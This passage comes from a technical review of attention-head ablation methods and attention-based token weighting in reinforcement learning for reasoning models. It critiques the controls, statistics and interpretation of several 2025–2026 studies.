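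Dong and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, suggest that punctuation marks store information from earlier text and pass it on. If so, part of the original idea would still hold, since the model would be returning to a fixed point in its reasoning. But colouring the tokens by score and reading the highlighted words would give a misleading impression of what the model is using.

Dangal and Shakya tested how much punctuation matters by replacing it with line breaks at various distances before a target word. As a control, they replaced the same number of random content words. In three small models, replacing punctuation did more damage than the control at only 1 of 62 combinations of model and distance. Replacing prepositions did more damage than the control at 16 of 21 distances in one of the models, OPT-1.3B. The punctuation result doesn't rule out the idea that punctuation stores information,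 because a line break is also a delimiter and could store the same information. The measured effects also varied by up to a factor of two between repeated runs.

Another finding makes it unclear whether high flow has much to do with the answer. Dong and colleagues changed the format of the final answer and found that the top 40% of tokens stayed almost the same, with an overlap of 1.00 when the answer included an explanation and 0.93 when it was multiple choice. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but if punctuation attracts attention from everywhere, it will score high whatever the target. Tracing the flow to an unrelated sentence in the middle of the response would show whether the same tokens still score highest.

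To help determine what punctuation does, one could swap the value vectors of two full stops in the same response while leaving the attention weights unchanged. The swap should disrupt the later reasoning if full stops store summaries, but make almost no difference if they are attention sinks.

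## Testing what heads do by removing them

Blocking attention to a token can show that later text depends on it, but not which heads matter. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means removing some heads and measuring what the model can no longer do. The labels "local", "global" and "receiver" all come from attention maps, so researchers can use ablation to check whether the labels describe anything the model uses.

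Removing heads is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked an existing ablation program and found that it had never removed any heads.

### Removing one head and nothing else

An attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side, multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. Because the multiplication mixes the heads' outputs, each number in the result can depend on every head.

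Suppose a layer has two heads, which output 2 and 1. The projection computes two numbers from these outputs, "first plus twice the second" and "three times the first minus the second", so the layer writes (4, 5). Setting the first head's output to zero before the projection gives (2, −1), which is what the layer would write without that head. The faulty program instead set the first of the layer's numbers to zero after the projection, giving (0, 5). This erases both heads' contributions to the first number and keeps the first head's contribution to the second number.

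Huang compared the two versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated list of words, so after "river table green seven. river table green" the model should write "seven". Huang measured each head's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the right word when that head was removed. The effects in the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. The faulty version still runs and produces a ranking, so the researcher gets no sign of the fault.

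### What to put in the head's place

Zero is the simplest replacement for a head's output, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for the model. If one number in the output is always between 4.5 and 5.5, later layers will have adapted to a value of about 5. Setting it to zero removes both that constant and the small variation that depends on the text, and the damage may come mostly from the missing constant.

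Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, which removes only the variation. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this just before the output projection, with averages from ordinary text. The choice of texts matters because an average over solutions to mathematics problems, for example, would preserve whatever the head writes in all such solutions. Researchers can also replace the head's output with its output from a different text, or with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

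*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zeroing as a test of whether the model needs the head at all, but accepts that it doesn't measure the head's normal effect very faithfully. Mean ablation seems better for testing the sawtooth and the stripes, which are about how heads respond to particular tokens. Huang used only zeroing and lists that as a limitation.

### Measures, controls and fresh data

Removing a head can worsen a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. GPT-2 small got none of a set of simple additions right, so its accuracy on them couldn't fall. It got 99.5% of the copying problems right, with an average log-probability of −0.83 for the right word, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. A removal that lowers the log-probability by 0.41 cuts this to about 29%, but accuracy doesn't change if the right word is still the most likely one. Log-probability shows the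 loss in both tasks.

Huang then chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems and tested them on the other half, because some heads reach the top of any ranking by luck. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind lowered it as much as the chosen five.

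Removing the five heads clearly does damage, but the damage may not be specific to copying. It hurt addition, which involves no repeated lists, about two-thirds as much as copying, a difference of only 0.139. Removing randomly chosen heads produced a difference at least that large in about 8% of draws, and in 27% of draws in a larger repeat. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which all later layers depend on, so general damage is a plausible explanation. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the effect was specific to copying.

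Removing heads can also improve a model. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) sorts heads into those that help with a task, those that make no difference and those that interfere. Removing the interfering heads raised the probability of the right answer. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets of heads whose removal raises accuracy. With hundreds of heads to choose from, some sets will seem to help by chance, so the paper chooses heads on one set of data and tests them on another.

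### When the rest of the model makes up for the loss

Huang removed heads one at a time, which can make two heads that do the same job both look unimportant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Removing the five clearest induction heads in each of several models reduced the gain from seeing a text repeated by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model.

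The best-known case of compensation comes from GPT-2 small, where three heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On average, the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

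To find such backups, they measured the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked heads by how much the effect grew. Given one known backup and one other head, this ranking put the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best score computed from the intact model did so 67% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking's figure dropped to about 40%, so the growth depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

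Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this apparent self-repair comes from later components that were already counteracting the head before it was removed. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component always subtracts an amount proportional to the head's output, in this case 2. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. The score would fall by the same amount if nothing had counteracted the head and a backup component that became active only after the removal added 2.

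Weakening the signal by degrees can separate the two explanations. A component that pushes back in proportion should ease off steadily, whereas one that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. If a component has the value $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

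$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The dose is 1 when the component keeps its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it takes its partner's value. For later components, they found that the contribution to the right verdict approximately follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ pushes back and is called a counterweight. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, as expected if the response is steady. In the example with Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

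The dose also shows why two ablations can disagree. If a component has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past a complete reversal. If the values are 4.5 and 3.5, zeroing it gives a dose of −8. Zeroing can therefore do much more than delete a signal, by an amount that varies from text to text.

The title is broader than the experiments support. They cover one main task, measured at a single token, and the 81 components are mostly single neurons, chosen because their output had a recognizable connection to words for truth and falsehood. The results of Gong and colleagues are also compatible with the counterweight account, since a component that had been working against the main heads could also become more important once those heads were removed. The two accounts differ on what the backups were doing before the removal. If Ahmad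 and colleagues are right, the small drop is the head's true net effect in the working model but not its whole contribution.

### Removing local and global heads

Jeon and Ham compare the two groups most directly, using diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order. They wrote artificial documents about clients, projects and codenames, with blanks in the middle and the facts needed to fill them at varying distances on both sides. In each layer, they set to zero the outputs of either the quarter of heads with the longest average reach (global) or the quarter with the shortest (local). Removing the global heads lowered accuracy considerably more than removing the local ones, and the gap widened as the facts moved further from the blanks. Two other diffusion models showed similar trends.

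Choosing the same number of heads in every layer prevents either group from doing more damage simply because it is concentrated in more important layers. General damage also doesn't easily explain the widening gap, because it should hurt performance at every distance. Removing a random quarter of the heads, and repeating the test with mean ablation, would show how much of the loss comes from removing that many heads, regardless of which ones.

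The result may not carry over to models that write from left to right. When a diffusion model starts filling in a text, many words next to a blank are blank too, so it has to rely on distant text. A left-to-right model always has the words just before the one it is predicting. Jeon and Ham use this difference to explain why a related method, which strengthens the output of global heads, worked less well on a left-to-right model. The method raised the diffusion model LLaDA-8B's score on a test of long texts from 26.2 to 29.5. On another such test, the left-to-right Llama-3.2-3B scored 21.8 without the method and between 21.1 and 21.9 at the five strengths they tried.

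Attention sinks are another reason for doubt. They put idle heads in the global group, and removing those heads would do little even if the heads that really read distant text were essential.

There is some evidence from left-to-right models. The 1,024-token windows that Ghaddar and colleagues imposed test whether a head needs its long reach while leaving its local work intact. One of their fixed rankings starts with the heads that have the shortest attention distance. These are the scores for finding hidden facts when they restricted that share of the heads in four Qwen3 models:

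| Model size | No heads | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 92.7 | 80.7 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| 8 billion | 99.1 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 |
| 14 billion | 99.6 | 96.9 | 87.0 | 30.2 |
| 30 billion | 99.4 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 41.2 |

In the three larger models, restricting the most local quarter of the heads to nearby tokens did little harm, so a short attention distance is some evidence that a head doesn't need distant tokens. In the smallest model, restricting half the heads ruined performance. Completing the comparison would require a test that restricts the longest-reaching heads first.

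Even a perfect sort would not give each group its own separate job, because long-range heads can depend on local ones. Induction heads, for example, rely on previous-token heads to mark each token with the one before it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three models and measured how often they continued a repeated sequence correctly:

| Model | Intact | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
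|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the intact models already failed almost every time, so it could hardly fall further. In OLMoE, removing random heads also caused most of the drop. Measuring log-probabilities would be a much better test. If the dependence is real, removing local heads will hurt performance on some long-range tasks, but that drop won't show that those heads attend to distant tokens.

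### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested whether reasoning depends on receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They used 32 competition problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves between 10% and 90% of the time, so accuracy could rise or fall, and ran the model 16 times on each. They removed receiver heads in one condition and, as a control, the same number of other heads from each layer in another. With no heads removed, the model solved 64.1% of the problems.

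| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 heads removed, more than a quarter of the model's total, the gap of almost ten points was statistically significant (p = .02). Excluding runs that never reached an answer barely changed the gap.

At both sizes, removing the control heads caused a drop about three-quarters as large as removing the receiver heads, so most of the loss is not specific to receiver heads. The significant result comes from the largest of three sizes, where the control heads were not all chosen at random. Receiver heads made up more than half of some late layers, so too few other heads remained to match them. In those layers, the control used the heads with the most evenly spread attention, including some that were also in the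 receiver group. This overlap would shrink the gap between the two drops, but heads with evenly spread attention may matter less than average, which would widen it.

Other researchers have met the same limit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The matched control group had to share 222 heads with that group, and removing it destroyed 90.5% of the measured ability. When a group is this large, even a good control mostly measures how well a model tolerates damage.

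Removing heads chosen for their effect on a task can do far more harm than removing receiver heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one head from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on GSM8K from 78.5 to 50.4, and removing five lowered it to 30.1. Its general performance fell by only 1.1 points. The models and problems differ, but removing these five heads, out of about a thousand, did more harm than removing 256 receiver heads from the other model. Concentrated attention is at best a weak sign that a model's reasoning depends on a head.

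### Choosing heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, chose heads by what they write to the residual stream. Their method, LOCOS, multiplies each attention weight by how strongly the resulting output favours the right answer:

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ij}\; u_y \cdot (W_O v_j)$$

Here $W_O$ is the head's part of the output projection, and $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to score the answer token $y$. In the paper's example, a text connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about zero. Another gives it only 0.08 but has a $\phi$ of 1.3. Ranking by attention would put the first head above the second, even though the second does more to favour the correct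 answer.

LOCOS sums $\phi$ over the sentence that contains the fact and subtracts the average sum for a stretch of the same length elsewhere. In another illustration, the 12 tokens of the key sentence contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head scores 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. Without the subtraction, a head that favours "Yuki" wherever it attends would also score high.

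They tested the choice on NoLiMa, where the question and the hidden fact share almost no words, so the model has to understand the fact to find it. The older method credits a head when the token it attends to most is also the token the model writes next, which rarely happens on NoLiMa. These are the results for Qwen3-8B after removing 50 heads, using ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the reply matches the right answer:

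| How the heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention alone, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Older method, on tests of literal copying | 0.292 |
| Older method, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Removing random heads never brought the score below 0.358. About half of the advantage over the older method comes from comparing the key sentence with the rest of the text, as the third row shows. This comparison needs no information about what a head writes. LOCOS was clearly better than attention with the same subtraction in three of six models and about equal in two. It was worse in Gemma-3-27B, where the score was 0.369 after removing the 20 heads chosen by LOCOS and 0.118 after removing the 20 chosen by attention.

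To address the objection that removing heads that favour the right answer is bound to make it less likely, Gema and colleagues also removed the heads with the most negative scores, and performance barely changed. They describe these as heads that favour the answer on the basis of other parts of the text. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the key sentence and makes the answer less likely, and removing such a head would not be expected to hurt performance. The test therefore weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

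The model could still recall facts and do simple arithmetic after losing the LOCOS heads, so the removal didn't break it completely. But those questions were short, while the NoLiMa texts ran to thousands of tokens. The same removal cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on a test that combines facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on one that tracks objects through a story. The heads may therefore help the model handle long texts in general. Removing random heads is also a lenient control, because the best-scoring LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are concentrated in late layers.

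Gema and colleagues remove heads in an unusual way. They call it mean ablation, but they replace a head's query rather than its output, so the head still attends and writes, without regard to the current token. One appendix describes an average query, which could leave the head attending to the attention sink, and another describes a query of zeros, which would make it attend to every token equally. Replacing the output just before the projection would avoid this ambiguity.

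A similar experiment could test the claim about local and global heads in a left-to-right model. It would classify heads as local or global while ignoring attention to the sink, then select equal numbers of each from every layer. It would replace each group's outputs with their averages in turn and measure the log-probability of each token in correct solutions. If local heads link tokens within a phrase and global heads retrieve earlier results, removing local heads should mainly lower the log-probability of tokens in the middle of a phrase. Removing global heads should mainly lower it for numbers repeated from many tokens earlier.

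## Using attention signals in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues also put WAAD and FAI to practical use, by making models learn more from the tokens that score high on them. Their method modifies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks the final results. They built on GRPO, a common version that compares each answer with the others in its group:

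$$\hat A = \frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for an answer, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat A$ is the answer's advantage. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

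Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. In a correct solution to the jewels problem, "25" gets no more credit than the full stop at the end. A wrong solution may contain one slip among twenty sound steps, and training discourages the slip and the sound steps equally. Over many answers, training should still favor the sound steps, because they appear more often in correct solutions, but this takes a lot of samples. Researchers call the problem of dividing the reward among tokens "credit assignment".

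### Three ways to weight the tokens

Li and colleagues multiply each token's advantage by a weight, which is 1.5 for selected tokens and 1 for the rest. Their opener scheme looks for places where WAAD changes sharply from one token to the next:

$$\Delta_t = |\mathrm{WAAD}_t - \mathrm{WAAD}_{t+1}|$$

It boosts the 40% of tokens with the largest $\Delta_t$. Their anchor scheme boosts the 40% with the highest FAI.

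The shared scheme starts from the anchors. The text just before an anchor often largely determines which token the anchor will be, so boosting the anchor alone may have little effect. If an anchor has a low WAAD and WAAD changed sharply one to three tokens earlier, the scheme moves a share $\alpha$ of the anchor's extra 0.5 to the opener before it. Li and colleagues don't report the value of $\alpha$.

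Suppose a model writes "20. So Aaron has 25", with the full stop as a separate token, and let $\alpha$ be one half. With made-up scores, the weights are:

| Token | WAAD | Change to next token | FAI | Opener scheme | Anchor scheme | Shared scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| . | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| So | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
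| Aaron | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Half of the boost for "25" goes to "So" instead. "20" keeps all of its boost, assuming no sharp change came just before it. If the answer is correct and has an advantage of 0.58, a weight of 1.5 raises a token's advantage to 0.87. The boost applies only to answers with an advantage of zero or more, so the penalty for wrong answers is still spread evenly across their tokens.

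The opener scheme also selects tokens that aren't openers. It ignores the sign of the change in WAAD, so a rise counts as much as a fall, and the full stop before "So" gets a boost too. Where WAAD jumps at one token and drops straight back at the next, the scheme tends to select both the peak and the token before it.

### The results

The main tests used five mathematics benchmarks, a set of questions from many subjects, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. One control boosted random tokens, and the other boosted tokens with high entropy.

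| Tokens boosted | Countdown | Questions | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Mathematics, 4B model, long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| High entropy | 57.7 | 48.0 | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Openers | 59.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Anchors | 60.4 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Shared | 63.1 | 50.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

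The random control matters because boosting 40% of the tokens raises the average weight in a correct answer from 1 to 1.2. In mathematics, a random boost changed almost nothing, so the extra weight alone doesn't explain the gains there. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, GRPO scored 83.9, the random boost 89.3 and the shared scheme 93.5, so the random boost achieved more than half of the shared scheme's gain over GRPO. Either extra weight on correct answers helps with these puzzles, or training runs can differ by several points by chance.

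Sharing the boost between anchors and openers does little in the long-context runs, where it beats boosting openers alone by 0.1.

Boosting low-scoring tokens hurt performance more than boosting high-scoring ones helped. When Li and colleagues boosted the bottom 40% instead, the 8B model's average fell from 39.4 to 37.6 with the opener scheme, 33.1 with the anchor scheme and 32.5 with the shared scheme. Under the shared scheme, boosting the top tokens gave an average almost eleven points higher than boosting the bottom ones, which is the best evidence that the scores identify the tokens that matter in training.

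The revised paper adds more models, tested on a slightly different set of mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Shared scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 8.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.3 | 49.3 |

The gain appears in every model, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one Qwen model. The revision also compares the schemes with other ways of assigning credit on the 8B model. The closest competitor was CAPO, which uses a language model to judge the reasoning. It scored 41.4, below the shared scheme's 43.2 but slightly above the opener scheme's 41.3, although the paper describes its schemes as consistently better than these methods.

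### Running peaks and single runs

The training curves in the paper look smoother and steadier than the training probably was. They plot a running peak:

$$E_t = \alpha \max(x_t, E_{t-1}) + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest score, $E_t$ is the plotted value, and $\alpha$ is now a smoothing factor. The curve never falls. If a model scores 40, then 44, then 36 from then on, a curve with $\alpha$ = 0.5 rises to 42 and stays there. The formula also makes unstable runs look better. A model that alternates between 36 and 44 has a curve that climbs towards 44, while a model that always scores 40 has the same average but its curve stays at 40.

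The tables may have the same problem. MATH500, one of the benchmarks, has 500 problems, so a single attempt at each gives a score that is a multiple of 0.2. The tables contain scores such as 77.1 and 79.7, which must be averages over several attempts or values from the smoothed curves.

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. It reports results for the same 8B model, trained on mathematics with a related algorithm called DAPO. Over three runs, the average score was 34.39 ± 0.47 with ordinary training and 37.15 ± 0.77 with the paper's own weighting. If these are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.9 by chance. By that standard, the gain of 3.8 points on the 8B model is well beyond chance variation, and the gain of 2.1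 on the 4B model probably is too. The differences among the three schemes on the 4B model, 0.4 to 1.0, are too small to rank them.

The way the settings were chosen probably inflates the gains somewhat. WAAD caps distances at 10 tokens. On the 4B model, the opener scheme scored 38.6 with that cap, but 37.2 with a cap of 5 and 37.0 with a cap of 20, about the same as GRPO. Scores also varied with the share of tokens boosted. On the 8B model, the shared scheme scored 40.6 when it boosted 20% of tokens, 43.2 at 40%, 40.2 at 60% and 40.7 at 80%. The chosen value was the best in every comparison, and the comparisons used the same benchmarks as the main results. Picking the best of several noisy runs gives a score that a fresh run would be unlikely to match. Choosing the settings on a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

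### What a training gain shows

In their ICML summary, Li and colleagues write that their method "focuses learning on the moments that actually matter". The results support this if "matter" means useful to reinforce, but they don't show that the model plans at openers or that anchors organise its reasoning. Boosting learning at these points can help for other reasons.

Answer length is one possible reason. The 4B model scored 37.1 when prompt and answer had to fit in 1,024 tokens and 44.8 when they could take up 8,192, so the short limit evidently prevented many correct answers. A scheme that made the model more concise would raise its score under that limit even without improving its reasoning. Length can't be the whole explanation, because there was still a gain of 2.5 points in the long-context runs. Comparing answer lengths would show how much it contributes.

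Much of the gain from Li and colleagues' anchors could also come from learning where to end a clause or a line of working, since the anchors include many punctuation marks. In FlowTracer, Dong and colleagues applied the same 1.5 boost to the 40% of tokens that carry the most flow from question to answer, and the 4B model scored 39.4. It still scored 38.8 when they boosted only high-flow punctuation and other delimiters, but 37.6 when they boosted only high-flow content words, little better than GRPO's 37.1.

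A rule that needs no attention map would be a good control. It could boost tokens that are numbers, punctuation marks or the word after a punctuation mark, up to 40% of all tokens. If this worked as well as the shared scheme, the training results would provide no evidence for WAAD or FAI.

FlowTracer's results don't show that tracing whole paths improves on simpler scores. It scored 39.4 on the 4B model and 43.4 on the 8B model, each only 0.2 above the shared scheme, and 48.6 in the long-context test, 1.3 above it. The lead looks larger in the FlowTracer paper because the "Attention" baseline for mathematics matches the average scores of the opener scheme, which is weaker than the shared scheme. On the 8B model, the lead therefore appears to be 2.1 instead of 0.2. Both papers print the same GRPO scores for these tests, so FlowTracer's results aren't an independent check of the baseline.

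Dong and colleagues did test how much depends on the size of the boost:

| Weight on high-flow tokens | Average score, 4B model |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 (GRPO) | 37.1 |
| 1.2 | 38.2 |
| 1.5 | 39.4 |
| 1.8 | 37.8 |
| 2.0 | 33.3 |
| 3.0 | 29.7 |

Emphasising the right tokens too strongly is worse than not emphasising them. Setting each token's weight in proportion to its flow also failed, with a score of 28.7. Dong and colleagues explain that a few tokens carry most of the flow, so those tokens would dominate the update. They conclude that flow is reliable for ranking tokens but not for measuring how much credit each deserves.

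### High-entropy tokens

Before these schemes, researchers had tried concentrating training on the tokens where the model is least certain. The best-known example is *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). According to *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, it found that a small share of high-entropy tokens act as forks in the reasoning and can account for most of the effect of training.

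High-entropy tokens overlap with Li and colleagues' openers, since entropy is higher than average at WAAD peaks. In the eight answers that Li and colleagues broke down by exact position, entropy peaks and WAAD peaks coincided about a third of the time. The overlap is evidently too small for one to replace the other. Boosting high-entropy tokens added 0.1 points on the 4B model, while boosting openers added 1.5. Li and colleagues also tried Wang and colleagues' method on the 8B model, where it scored 40.9, against 41.3 for openers and 39.4 for GRPO.

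*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also found no benefit on average. A model trained only on high-entropy tokens averaged 34.35 across benchmarks, almost the same as with ordinary training. Its score on MATH rose from 71.8 to 74.4, but its score on the much harder AIME problems fell from 5.8 to 1.8.

Hu and colleagues steered a finished model instead of training one, and found entropy more useful than WAAD. A second model estimated how good the answer would be after each candidate next token, and they used those estimates to adjust the candidates' probabilities. To save computation, they did this only at selected tokens. For Qwen3 models, adjusting 20% of the tokens was enough to match or beat versions with extensive further training.

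Timing may explain the disagreement, since Hu and colleagues had to use the previous token's WAAD. In training, the whole answer is available, so WAAD can be measured at the correct token.

### Starting again from heavily attended steps

Attention can also guide where a model explores. In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model finish an answer, return to a heavily attended step and write new continuations from there. Training can then credit each step based on whether its continuations succeed, so attention determines which steps to test but not their rewards.

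Their method, AttnRL, splits an answer into steps at blank lines. It scores a step by adding up the attention it receives from steps at least four later, and takes the highest total from any single head. From the top 20% of steps, it picks the two that come earliest. Many high-scoring steps plan or check the work, as Bogdan and colleagues had found with receiver heads. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for two DeepSeek reasoning models:

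| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 66.0 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| TreeRL | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| AttnRL | 57.2 | 68.7 |

TreeRL also restarts from the middle of answers but doesn't use attention to choose where. However, AttnRL's lead of about two points can't all be credited to attention, because AttnRL also skips problems that look too easy, explores hard ones more and adjusts the size of each training batch.

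To check that the chosen steps matter, Liu and colleagues zeroed the attention to one step and measured accuracy on AIME problems. Accuracy fell further when the step was in the top 20% by score than when it was not. But position may explain part of this difference. The score is a sum over later steps, so early steps tend to score higher because more steps follow them, and Liu and colleagues also found that disrupting early steps generally does more harm. A fair test of the method would therefore compare it with restarting from early steps chosen at random.

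### Attention entropy and other anchors

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* weights tokens by attention entropy, which measures how widely a token spreads its attention. The paper averages the heads in one layer, computes the entropy of the token's row and divides it by the logarithm of the number of available positions. It calls the 20% of tokens with the lowest values anchors and the 20% with the highest values explorers. These anchors attend to few positions, whereas Li and colleagues use "anchor" for a token that many later tokens attend to. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026), which trains models that reason about images, uses the word for tokens that attend strongly to the image.

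Attention entropy describes the same row of the map as WAAD, but the two can disagree completely. Three made-up rows at position 500 show how:

| Where the weight goes | WAAD | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the previous token, half on one 40 back | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| Evenly over the ten tokens before it | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| 90% on the attention sink, 10% on the previous token | 9.1 | 0.05 |

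The first two rows have the same WAAD, although one token attends to two positions and the other to ten. The third row has the lowest entropy because the heads do almost nothing at that token. The paper describes its anchors as tokens with "sparse selective support", but the formula includes attention to the sink, so some anchors may be tokens at which most heads do nothing.

Training on anchors alone was stable but lowered the average from 34.39 to 31.72. Training on explorers alone broke down in five of eight runs. The other three averaged 12.3 on AIME, compared with 5.8 for ordinary training. Because the 12.3 average leaves out the failed runs, the paper is right to treat it as a clue to what these tokens contain, not as evidence that the method works.

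The best approach, which scored 37.15, kept all the tokens and gave more weight to low-entropy tokens early in training and to high-entropy ones later. The paper's explanation is that the model needs stable updates before it can benefit from volatile ones, but the reverse order scored 36.85, and that difference is well within the variation between runs. The order mattered mainly on AIME, where the two versions scored 9.8 and 3.8.

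The choice of layer for the attention maps made little difference. The weighting scored 37.40 with maps from layer 8, 37.15 with layer 20 and 37.35 with layer 31. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a gain only in the middle third of the network. Both findings could be right, because the two studies use different scores, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell whether the middle layers' advantage in Li and colleagues' results is real.

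In a separate test, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* trained on a random fifth of the tokens in each answer and reached 97.8% of the score from training on all of them. Tokens evidently carry much of the same training information, so a selection can work well without including the points where the model decides how to proceed. To test what each signal contributes, a researcher could compute entropy, WAAD, FAI and attention entropy for the same answers, then boost only the tokens that one signal selects and the others don't.
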